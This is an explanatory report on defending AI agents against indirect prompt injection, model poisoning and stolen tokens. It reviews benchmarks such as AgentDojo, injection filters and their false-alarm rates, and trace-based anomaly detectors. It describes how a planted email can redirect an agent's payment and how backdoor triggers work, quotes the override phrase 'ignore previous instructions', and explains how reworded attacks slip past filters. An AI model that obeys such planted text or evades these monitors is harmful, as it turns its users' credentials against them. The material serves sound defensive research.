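# Detecting and containing prompt injection, model poisoning and stolen tokens in AI agents

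## How are agents attacked, and where can a defence intervene?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as email, files, payments or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, whose answers a person still has to act on, an agent acts by itself with credentials lent by its user or employer, which makes it worth attacking. Attackers can plant instructions in text that the agent will read (indirect prompt injection), tamper with the model before it is deployed (model poisoning), or steal and use the digital credential that the agent presents to other systems (token theft). Security firms, and more recently national cyber agencies, propose monitoring agents for abnormal behaviour and adjusting their permissions while they work.

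### One session, step by step

Agents work in a loop. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent as taking in instructions, fetching further context based on them, processing the results, possibly acting, and returning a response. The agent may fetch more data several times before it finishes.

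Take an assistant that handles email and payments for a small building firm. The owner types: "Pay the roofer's invoice that came this morning."

1. The program that runs the agent passes the request to the model, along with a description of every tool the model may call.
2. The model writes a tool call: search the mailbox for today's messages from the roofer. A model cannot open a mailbox, so the program sends the call to the mail service and attaches a token, a string of characters that the mail service accepts as proof of permission to read this mailbox.
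3. The mail service returns the tool output: the invoice, the amount, an account number, and anything else the sender chose to write. The program adds all of it to the text in front of the model.
4. The model writes the next call, a payment, with the payee, account number and amount as its arguments. The program attaches a second token, this one for the bank.
5. The bank returns a confirmation and the agent reports back to the owner.

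The record of these calls and outputs is the session's trace. Such tokens usually follow OAuth, a standard for issuing and delivering them. Booth and colleagues describe OAuth as the primary way of authorising agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and outside software. The simplest kind of token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it.

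### Where each attack enters

Planted text enters at step 3. Anyone who knows the firm's address can write to it, and the model will read the message. If the message contains an instruction to send the money to another account, and the model follows it, step 4 becomes a payment to the attacker, who has hijacked the agent without needing a password.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. SQL injection hides commands in the data that a website passes to its database, and programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which stop the database from ever treating input as a command. A language model has no equivalent boundary, because it predicts the next token (here, a word or piece of a word) from all the text so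 far, whoever wrote it. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, and David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that an outsider manipulates into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. The assistant can play this role because it has access to the firm's bank account, which the sender of the email does not.

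*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted identity.

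Model poisoning happens before step 1. An attacker tampers with the training data, the smaller set of examples used to fine-tune the model, or the model's weights. The result may be a backdoor, which is hidden misbehaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, the assistant could pay invoices correctly for months and go wrong only when one contains a certain phrase. The text at step 3 need not look like an instruction. Definitions of poisoning vary. *What is AI agent security?*, an IBM explainer by Belcic and Stryker, also counts corrupted outside data sources as "data poisoning", though an agent that reads a corrupted web page during a session is in much the same position as one that reads a planted email. The explainer treats memory poisoning as a separate attack, which corrupts the notes an agent keeps between sessions, so text planted on Monday can redirect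 a payment on Friday.

An attacker with a stolen token can bypass every step of the agent's process. Suppose the attacker finds the bank token in a carelessly stored configuration file and presents it directly to the bank. No request, email or model output is involved, so the agent's trace contains no record of the attack and only the bank can notice it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that theft becomes easier when organisations leave tokens unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. They also warn that an impostor with an agent's credentials can get past detection models tuned to normal behaviour until a confirmed anomaly surfaces.

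Planted text and leaked credentials have already caused incidents outside the laboratory, although how often is unclear. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites an exploit involving the GitHub connector for agents, an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini, and EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. It also reports leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that ranks software risks. Its August 2026 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first for the third year running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the number of recorded cases as relatively low. Because practitioners supply the ranking, it is a better measure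 of their concern than of losses.

### What a defence can observe or control

Behavioural analytics means recording what an agent does and using the records to build a behavioural baseline, a description of its normal activity. Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Security*, guidance from a firm that sells such monitoring, lists what a baseline includes: the pattern and frequency of calls, the volume of data and where it goes, running times, network traffic, and the locations from which the agent logs in. The baseline for the building firm's assistant might be that it reads thirty emails a day, makes three payments a week (nearly all to suppliers it has paid before), and sends every call from the same server.

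Anomaly detection software scores how far new activity departs from the baseline and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set threshold. A first payment to an unknown account, made seconds after the assistant opened a message from an unknown sender, should score high. Lasso Security's *Introducing Intent Security* proposes checking whether an action fits what the user has just requested before comparing it with past behaviour. If the user asks for a code upload and the agent exports a PDF, something is wrong even if the agent exports PDFs every day.

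Dynamic authorisation decides what an agent may do according to its current task, context or risk. It operates after the model proposes a payment in step 4 and before the request reaches the bank. With fixed permissions, an administrator grants access once, at set-up, and an attacker who arrives months later can still use it. A sample policy in Obsidian Security's *Top AI Agent Security Risks and How to Mitigate Them* lets a customer-service agent read customer data only during business hours, only if the data is public or internal, and only while the agent's anomaly score stays below 0.3. Updating a record requires a person's approval. The policy combines the three techniques, since the baseline produces the score and the score affects what the agent may do. As a result, a false alarm that would once have taken an analyst ten minutes to handle now stops the agent from doing its job.

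Some of these attacks are easier to detect than others. Planted text leaves both the email and the odd payment in the trace, so a defender can look for either. A stolen token shows up only in the records of the service that accepted it, so a baseline needs to include login locations as well as tool calls. Poisoning may be the hardest attack to detect with a baseline. If the model was compromised from its first day, the software will have learned to treat its harmful behaviour as normal, and a backdoor produces no behaviour to detect until its trigger appears.

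Detecting an attack is separate from preventing its effect. An alarm that sounds after the bank has moved the money correctly detects the attack, but the firm has still lost the money. Obsidian Security sets a target of under five minutes to detect a serious anomaly and under fifteen to isolate the agent, but the assistant can make a payment in seconds. A rule that permits payments only to approved accounts stops the diversion even if nobody recognises the attack. Booth and colleagues make the same distinction in their questions to industry, asking first which controls help prevent injection and then which can limit the damage once it has occurred.

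David C favours limits and wants designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, ordinary code with fixed rules, than on keeping malicious text away from the model. A simple version of the idea, which David C takes from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Applied strictly to the building firm, this would take away the assistant's bank token as soon as it opened the roofer's email, which would protect the account but also prevent the assistant from paying the invoice. Looser limits would allow the payment, but they would also allow some attacks, such as an inflated bill from an approved supplier. Unlike limits, detection may also reveal an attack at an early stage, because attackers usually have to refine an attack, as David C points out, and a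 run of failed tool calls may be a sign of one.

### Who recommends the combination

Security vendors are the most enthusiastic advocates of continuous monitoring, and the two cited here sell products that do it. Obsidian Security presents behavioural analytics, anomaly detection and dynamic authorisation as the answer to injection and stolen tokens, and its companion guide adds model poisoning to those threats. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* promotes continuous monitoring of the tools an agent uses, the data it touches and changes to its permissions.

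OWASP published its first ranking of security risks for agents in December 2025, with hijacked goals, misused tools and abused identities as the top three. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarises the ranking's guiding principle as "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. In NIST's more tentative draft of February 2026, Booth and colleagues recommend no particular defence. They ask whether authorisation policies can change when an agent's context changes, and how to grant an agent minimum privilege when its actions are hard to predict.

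In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gave the clearest official endorsement of an approach close to the vendors' programme. They recommend detecting anomalies with rules or behavioural baselines, with alerts or pauses when something looks unusual. They also recommend trusting an agent less when it behaves abnormally, issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed, and checking every request against a central policy. The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an assistant with access to the company's bank account.

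Error rates are scarce in this literature. Neither the six agencies nor Belcic and Stryker give any. Obsidian Security gives false-positive figures of below 5% in one guide and below 2% in the other, but these are targets for the customer's security team, not results from a product. The company doesn't define the percentage in either guide, and 2% of harmless sessions is a very different quantity from 2% of tool calls or of alarms.

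### How to count a detector's errors

To illustrate the differences, suppose a detector scores 1,000 of the assistant's sessions, 100 of which are attacks. The last column counts the harmless sessions in which the assistant would complete the owner's task if nothing interrupted it.

| Detector's score | Attack sessions | Harmless sessions | Harmless sessions with the task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
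| High | 80 | 18 | 15 |
| Medium | 15 | 182 | 165 |
| Low | 5 | 700 | 630 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 810 |

If the firm sets the alarm to sound only on high scores, it catches 80 of the 100 attacks, so the detection rate (also called recall, or the true-positive rate) is 80% and the miss rate is 20%. The alarm also sounds for 18 of the 900 harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of 2%. Lowering the threshold to include medium scores raises the detection rate to 95% and the false-positive rate to 22% (200 of 900).

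Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. Without a detector, the agent completes 810 of 900 tasks, or 90%. If each alarm halts the session, utility falls to 88% with the stricter threshold for raising an alarm and to 70% with the looser one. Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one would catch 15 more attacks per hundred, but the agent would complete just over a fifth fewer tasks.

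AUROC summarises a detector's scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session, with ties counted as half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of an attack and a harmless session. The attack scores higher in 81,060 of them and the two tie in 7,670, so the AUROC is (81,060 + 3,835) ÷ 90,000, or about 0.94. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The 88% arrangement and the 70% arrangement both have an AUROC of 0.94, so the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

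Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is 80 out of 98 here, but only because one session in ten is an attack. It falls steeply when attacks are rare. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per tool call or per session. If a detector's errors are independent and it wrongly flags 2% of tool calls, it will raise at least one false alarm in about a third of harmless twenty-call sessions.

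### AgentDojo

To test injection attacks safely, many researchers use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four settings with working tools and invented data: an office workspace (email, calendar and cloud files), the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker goal in that setting is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. This is almost exactly the building firm's situation.

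The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which gives 240 cases for the workspace, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for the bank, 629 in all. It has since grown to more than 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The planted text sits where a stranger could plausibly have put it, in the body of an email or on a web page, and where the agent must read it to do its task. Ordinary code then checks the simulated world to see whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

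They report three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent still solves the user's task without doing anything harmful. Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker achieves the entire goal. For example, one travel goal requires the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email out the user's personal details. If the agent does only one of these, the attack counts as failed.

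Later studies reuse this design with different defences and models. *StepGuard* (2026) added a second model to check each call before it reached the tools, then measured both attack success and utility. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four settings.

An attack's success rate depends partly on how well the attack is written. In a 2024 experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a planted message that addressed the agent's user in general terms succeeded 45.8% of the time, while one that used a wrong name for the user succeeded 23.2% of the time. The models tested that year have long since been replaced, but a defence can still look strong because it was tested against poorly written attacks. For that reason, Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks tailored to each new defence.

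AgentDojo covers only prompt injection, not model poisoning or stolen tokens. In its original form, it gives the agent one task at a time, so it cannot test planted text that has no effect until the user asks for something useful to the attacker. It also has 629 attack cases and only 97 harmless tasks, whereas nearly every message in a working mailbox is harmless.

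## Can a filter spot injected instructions before the agent reads them?

A filter screens each tool output before the program adds it to the text the model reads. In the building firm's session, it would check the roofer's email at step 3, before the assistant could act on it. Filters are easy to add because they require no change to the agent or its model. Some catch most planted commands and rarely flag harmless text. Others would block most of an agent's ordinary work, and a good result on one test doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

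### How a filter decides

Most filters are text classifiers, small language models that developers train on examples labelled harmless or malicious. One of them is Prompt Guard 2, which Meta offers in two sizes, 86M and 22M. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe it as one part of a defence system that Meta runs in production. A classifier of this kind works in four steps:

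1. The program sends the tool output to the classifier. Prompt Guard 2 can read only 512 tokens at a time, so the program splits a longer email into segments.
2. The classifier gives each segment a score between 0 and 1, and the program keeps the highest.
3. The program compares that score with a threshold, usually 0.5.
4. If the score is over the threshold, the program drops the output, passes it on with a warning, or stops the session and asks a person what to do.

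In one experiment in *RAISED* (2026), the program replaced each flagged output with a short notice that it had omitted the data because of an injection. If the roofer's email were flagged by mistake, the assistant would not see the invoice it needed to pay.

Developers also have to decide what counts as an attack. According to its documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's classifier flags only text that explicitly tries to override a model's earlier instructions. The previous version also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because it considered the label too broad to be useful. An email that politely asks for payment to a new account would probably fall outside the narrower definition.

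Some classifiers treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack wherever it appears, because many known attacks in their training examples contain phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, give the example of a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning in some code, which the open-source filter ProtectAI v2 labels an injection. They built a test of 339 harmless sentences containing such trigger words. None of the four open-source filters they tried got more than 60% of them right, when guessing would get 50%. To train a better filter, later renamed PIGuard, they fed it each token in its vocabulary separately, noted which tokens it flagged, and added 1,000 harmless passages containing those tokens to its training data.

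A general language model can do the same job using both the tool output and the user's request. The program gives it both and asks whether the output contains instructions that go beyond the request. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. The request matters because the same sentence can be harmless in one session and an attack in another. "Send the March invoices to this address" is fine if the owner told the assistant to handle whatever the accountant needed, but suspicious if the owner only wanted a summary of the morning's mail. A classifier that reads only the email gives it the same score in both cases. Judges take more compute because even a small general model has tens of times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as a typical classifier, and it has to run on every tool output.

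### Testing filters on what tools return

Developers often choose a filter by its benchmark scores. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular benchmark, BIPIA, which inserts 250 malicious instructions into emails, web pages, tables, news articles and answers to programming questions. BIPIA predates most agents, and tests whether a model answering a single question about a document will follow an instruction hidden in it.

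Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) compared open-source filters using the email and table parts of BIPIA, and singled out PIGuard as effective. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables. However, the harmless examples were chat prompts from another collection, and the precision figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of them.

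Zhuowen Liu, who did not work on *InjecGuard*, checked in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) whether such scores predict how a filter will behave inside an agent. Liu ran fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026, along with two general models used as judges (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), on BIPIA and on the outputs of two simulated sets of tools.

Liu used AgentDojo's answer key, which lists the correct tool calls for each user task, to get outputs that were certain to be harmless. With no attack present, Liu made those calls using ordinary code instead of a language model and recorded the 339 outputs. Liu then planted attack text in every place that AgentDojo provides for it, repeated the calls, and counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. The simpler method of searching for the attack text failed because AgentDojo reformats long passages when it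 returns them.

The other set of tools came from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether customer-service agents for a shop and an airline can deal with a simulated customer and follow company rules. Liu obtained 1,533 harmless outputs from its answer key. τ-bench is not a security test and contains no attacks, so Liu added attack texts from a separate collection, InjecAgent, to product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write.

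### False alarms

At their default thresholds, the fifteen detectors flagged between 0% and 93.1% of the harmless tool outputs. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to update a password and pay a bill, and the password tool returns the message "Password updated." PIGuard scores this message 1.00, the highest possible. An agent using that filter would fail the task even though nobody had attacked it.

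ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which would stop 69.1% of the tasks. The share of tasks is larger because each task needs about three and a half tool outputs on average, and Liu assumes that a single false alarm stops it. A live agent may sometimes finish without the missing output. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of its harmless tasks without a filter and 54.4% with PIGuard. That loss is smaller than Liu's count of stopped tasks would suggest, but it is still more than a third of the tasks the agent completed without a filter. *CausalArmor* (2026) also reports that trained classifiers in general often blocked harmless outputs on AgentDojo.

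A filter that rarely flags ordinary prose may still flag too many harmless tool outputs to be usable in an agent. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 66.9% of the harmless outputs from τ-bench. Format seems to be a large part of the problem, because tools return records full of field names and punctuation. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. Another filter, Sheltron, accepts a label for the text's source. Labelling the τ-bench records as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

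Filters that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo also tended to raise many on τ-bench, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). The building firm could therefore get a good idea of how prone a filter is to false alarms by running it on a week of the assistant's ordinary tool outputs, without needing examples of attacks.

Newer filters can avoid frequent false alarms. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 classifier for agents, flagged none of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 0.7% of τ-bench's. The filter for web-browsing agents in *WARD* (2026) flagged about 0.3% of harmless steps in a test where two versions of an earlier filter flagged 7% and 13%.

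### Detection when false alarms are rare

Liu also measured how many attacks each filter catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless items, because a filter could avoid every false alarm by never flagging anything. This standard is demanding but sensible for an agent that reads far more harmless text than attacks. On AgentDojo, even a 1% false alarm rate would stop roughly one harmless task in thirty if the errors were independent.

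The table gives results for eight of the fifteen detectors and both judges. The false-alarm columns use the default threshold, and the detection columns use the 1% threshold for each benchmark. Liu does not give default false-alarm rates for the judges on AgentDojo's clean outputs.

| Filter | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
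|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
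| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen judge | – | – | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | – | – | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks on BIPIA, more than any other filter, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it catches 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks but also flags a fifth of the harmless outputs there. Some of those outputs, like the password message, score as high as any attack, so a threshold high enough to let them through also lets through nearly all the attacks. PIGuard's AUROC on this test is 0.83, which looks respectable but doesn't reflect this problem.

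Only four of the fifteen detectors kept false alarms near zero on both sets of agent tools and caught more than half of the attacks on each: Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Horizon-Labs missed about one in six AgentDojo attacks. The judges did worse than the best classifiers even though they were given the user's request. Giving the request to Sheltron, the one classifier that can accept it, worsened its results, but its developers do not document that use and may not have trained it for that.

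Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 (86M) detects 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, much more than Liu's 69.4%. Both figures may be right, because Meta used a private set of direct jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to break a model's rules. In Meta's own test on AgentDojo, the filter prevented 81.2% of attacks and reduced utility by 3%. It did far worse in *WebAgentGuard* (2026) on fake pop-ups in web pages, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 3.96 out of 100.

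Liu's detection rates are probably higher than a firm would get in real use. Liu set each threshold with the same harmless outputs used to test it, whereas a firm would have to choose a threshold in advance. The attacks were also fixed texts from public benchmarks, and attackers can lower a filter's detection rate by adapting their wording to it. The false-alarm rates may be too high or too low, because AgentDojo and τ-bench return tidy invented records, while real tools return messier web pages and long documents. The comparison leaves out closed commercial filters, so it offers no evidence about many products a firm might buy.

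### Why the rankings change

Filters' rankings on BIPIA were almost unrelated to their rankings on AgentDojo (correlation 0.01), and even the AgentDojo and τ-bench rankings agreed only weakly (0.28). Liu's explanation is that a filter works on text whose form resembles its training examples.

PIGuard provides the clearest evidence, because its developers have published its training data. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in that data, including emails and tables with attacks inserted. None contained attacks from the half of BIPIA that Liu used for testing, so PIGuard had not simply memorised the test attacks. But it had been trained on the same kinds of document, with attacks inserted in the same way.

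The training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. This let Liu separate the effect of an attack's words from the effect of the text around them. Training on an attack's words did not help PIGuard detect it in τ-bench's product records, where the surrounding text was new. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with an unfamiliar one.

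Horizon-Labs's training data, by contrast, includes five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks in those datasets, yet Horizon-Labs came first on both sets of agent tools. This fits Liu's explanation, but training on such data does not guarantee a good result. Sheltron's developers also trained it for agents, and it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's attacks. Most of the other developers publish too little about their data for anyone to check. Prompt Guard 2's results may owe as much to its definition of an attack as to its data. It is designed to catch blunt orders such as "ignore your previous instructions", and AgentDojo's attacks often take this form, while many of BIPIA's do not.

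In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security firm Zenity, found a similar weakness using a larger collection of data, which combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 harmless and malicious texts. The main experiments used probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) instead of the text itself. When Fomin trained the probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, as developers usually do, its AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin left one dataset out of the training and tested the probe on it, repeating this for each dataset in turn, the AUROC fell to 0.912. With three other language models, it fell by 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

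The usual test is too easy because many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can get the answer right by recognising where a text came from. Fomin showed that a separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. Fomin's collection of datasets includes harmless business emails from Enron. A probe trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged about 1% of them, but one trained without any Enron emails flagged 17%. A filter bought by the building firm would be just as new to the firm's email. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. These shortcuts may not cause the whole gap, because removing the ones Fomin had identified barely changed the result.

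Other detectors that read a model's internals have had similar problems. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), probes with standard training flagged most harmless cases that resembled attacks, partly because they had learned to respond to when a text arrived and how long it was. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested a method that measures how much of a model's attention goes to the user's task and how much to outside data. On AgentDojo's long, structured tool outputs, the method did little better than chance with most models.

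A judge needs no training on attacks, but its results depend heavily on how its prompt is worded. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four prompts. With the plainest, it caught 11% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless text. Telling it to act as a security analyst raised detection to 93%, but it then flagged 18.9% of harmless text, including 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. Liu tested judges with only one prompt, so a better one might improve their scores.

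### Which injections get through

BIPIA groups its attacks by what the attacker wants the model to do, so Liu could check which kinds each filter misses at a 1% false-positive rate. Task-irrelevant injections, which are instructions to do something unrelated and harmless, were the hardest to catch. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them. The next best filter, the original Prompt Guard, caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%.

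The filters still missed different kinds of injection. Sheltron caught 87% of task-relevant injections, which change how the model answers the user's question (by making it reply in code, for instance), but only 16% of injections that planted code intended to alter the user's system. The Qwen judge caught 61% of the code-planting injections and 1% of the task-relevant ones. Liu had prompted it to look for unrequested actions or tasks, and it may not have classed an oddly written answer as either.

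Some of these misses would do the building firm little harm. An email that makes the assistant answer an irrelevant question wastes a few seconds, while one that redirects a payment could cost thousands. All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent take an action, so its results are a better guide than BIPIA's to the risk of a diverted payment. Filters most easily recognise commands addressed to the model, but an attacker may not need one. A fraudulent email could state that the roofer has changed banks and give a new account number. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, found that a defence that detects and removes injected text was better at stopping planted commands than planted false facts.

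## How can a hijacked agent be recognised from its actions?

New wording may get an injection past a filter, but the attacker still needs the agent to do something. To divert the building firm's money, the hijacked assistant has to make a payment, and the payment appears in the session's trace however the attacker phrased the email. For this reason, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) describes tool-call records as a natural place to look for a hijack. But the trace will look normal if the harm requires no unusual call, as when planted text makes the assistant give its owner a false summary of a contract.

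### Building a baseline and scoring a session

Most trace detectors work in four steps:

1. The developer chooses which features to record, such as the tools the agent calls, their order, their arguments and the volume of data.
2. The software learns what is normal from past sessions that the developer believes are harmless. It may learn ranges for numbers, frequencies for categories, or common sequences of calls.
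3. It scores each new session by how far the session departs from those patterns.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm or blocks the next call.

Suppose the building firm has records of 200 harmless sessions in which the assistant made a payment. The firm picks three features and counts how often each of each feature's values occurred.

| Feature | Usual value | Unusual value |
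|---|---|---|
| Assistant checked the supplier's record before paying | Yes (95%) | No (5%) |
| Payee | Paid before (96%) | New (4%) |
| Amount | Up to £5,000 (90%) | Over £5,000 (10%) |

A simple score can be calculated by dividing 1 by the share for each feature and multiplying the three results, so that rare combinations score highly. Paying the roofer's usual invoice scores about 1.2 (1/0.95 × 1/0.96 × 1/0.90). A hijacked assistant that sends £6,000 to a new account without checking the supplier's record scores 20 × 25 × 10 = 5,000. If only two of the 200 past sessions scored above 200, the firm could set the threshold at 200 and expect a false-positive rate of about 1%.

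This baseline will still make mistakes. If the firm hires a plasterer and the owner asks the assistant to pay a £6,000 deposit, the assistant checks the records and pays a new account. The session scores about 263 and triggers a false alarm. If the roofer inflates a bill to £4,500, the payment scores 1.2 and goes through. Published detectors use more features and learn how those features vary together, but they too measure how unusual a session is, and unusual sessions are often harmless.

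### Four detectors that learn from past sessions

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) turns past traces into written rules. Its detector needs only a log of tool calls with their inputs and outputs, not the agent's prompts or reasoning. It works out the order in which tools are normally called and cuts each long trace into short units, and a language model then summarises similar units as a rule. In one example, an agent at a clinic has sent patients with knee pain and arm pain to orthopaedics, so the rule links those symptoms to that department. The detector checks first that each unit of a new trace has occurred before, and then that the rule's conditions hold. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the trace passes the first check but fails the second. TraceAegis runs after the session, so it can report an attack but can't prevent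 it.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's vulnerability-finding agent while the company's own testers attacked it. TraceAegis flagged 132 of the 140 sessions in which the testers had disturbed the agent's usual sequence of actions. In one attack, a payload hidden in a public code repository made the agent write its report before verifying its findings, and the attack also replaced a link to legitimate code with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected both changes.

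*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents Praetor, which checks every tool call before the tool receives it. It uses an automaton, a map of states and the moves allowed between them. Each state consists of the latest tool and up to three tools before it, and a move is allowed only if it occurred in past traces. Praetor drops states that occurred too rarely. If a customer-service agent has always read a ticket, written a summary and then sent an email, Praetor will block it from sending an email straight after reading the ticket.

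Praetor also checks arguments. For each move, it stores a range for numbers, a list of categories, and a limit on how far free text may differ in meaning from past examples. It measures that difference with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Each check takes about two milliseconds. Dang trained the customer-service version on 400 harmless traces. Of the multi-step attempts to extract data from that agent, 42% failed because they needed a tool that never appeared in those traces, so a list of permitted tools would have stopped them too. The other 58% used tools that appeared in the traces, but in a new order.

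*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a neural network to compress a sequence of an agent's steps into 128 numbers and then rebuild the sequence from them. After training on 5,752 harmless sequences, the network should rebuild familiar sequences well and strange ones badly, so a large rebuilding error suggests that something is wrong. Another part of the network learns which sequences go with which tasks, because a sequence may look sensible but be wrong for the task the agent was given. Trajectory Guard scores a whole sequence at once, so it can act before the first tool call only if the agent writes out its plan in advance.

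Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, represent a session as a graph. Each step is a point, and lines show which step came first, which agent gave work to another, and where data went. One neural network reads what the steps did, another reads the pattern of connections, and together they turn the graph into a list of numbers, *z*. Training uses harmless sessions, along with copies that the software has altered to break one regularity, for instance by making a step take data from an unexpected source. Skynet then sorts the harmless sessions into 150 clusters, each with a centre *c*. A new session's score is its squared distance from the nearest centre:

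score = minimum over *k* of ‖*z* − *c*ₖ‖²

The threshold is the score that fewer than 1% of the training sessions exceed. Skynet can score a finished session or update the score after every step, which takes about a tenth of a second or less on average. It could therefore pause a hijacked agent partway through a task, but only after the agent has taken a suspicious step.

### What the developers' tests measured

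| Detector | Harmless test sessions | Attacks and other anomalies | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, two best language models | 300 for each of two agents | 300 for each agent | Caught 93–97% | About 3–8% |
| Praetor, three agents with fixed workflows | 100 | 15,000 | Attack success fell from 79% to 2.2% | 2% of tasks failed |
| Trajectory Guard | 1,000 | 4,822 | Caught 86–93% | About 5% |
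| Skynet | 562 | 808 | Caught 89% | 0.9% |

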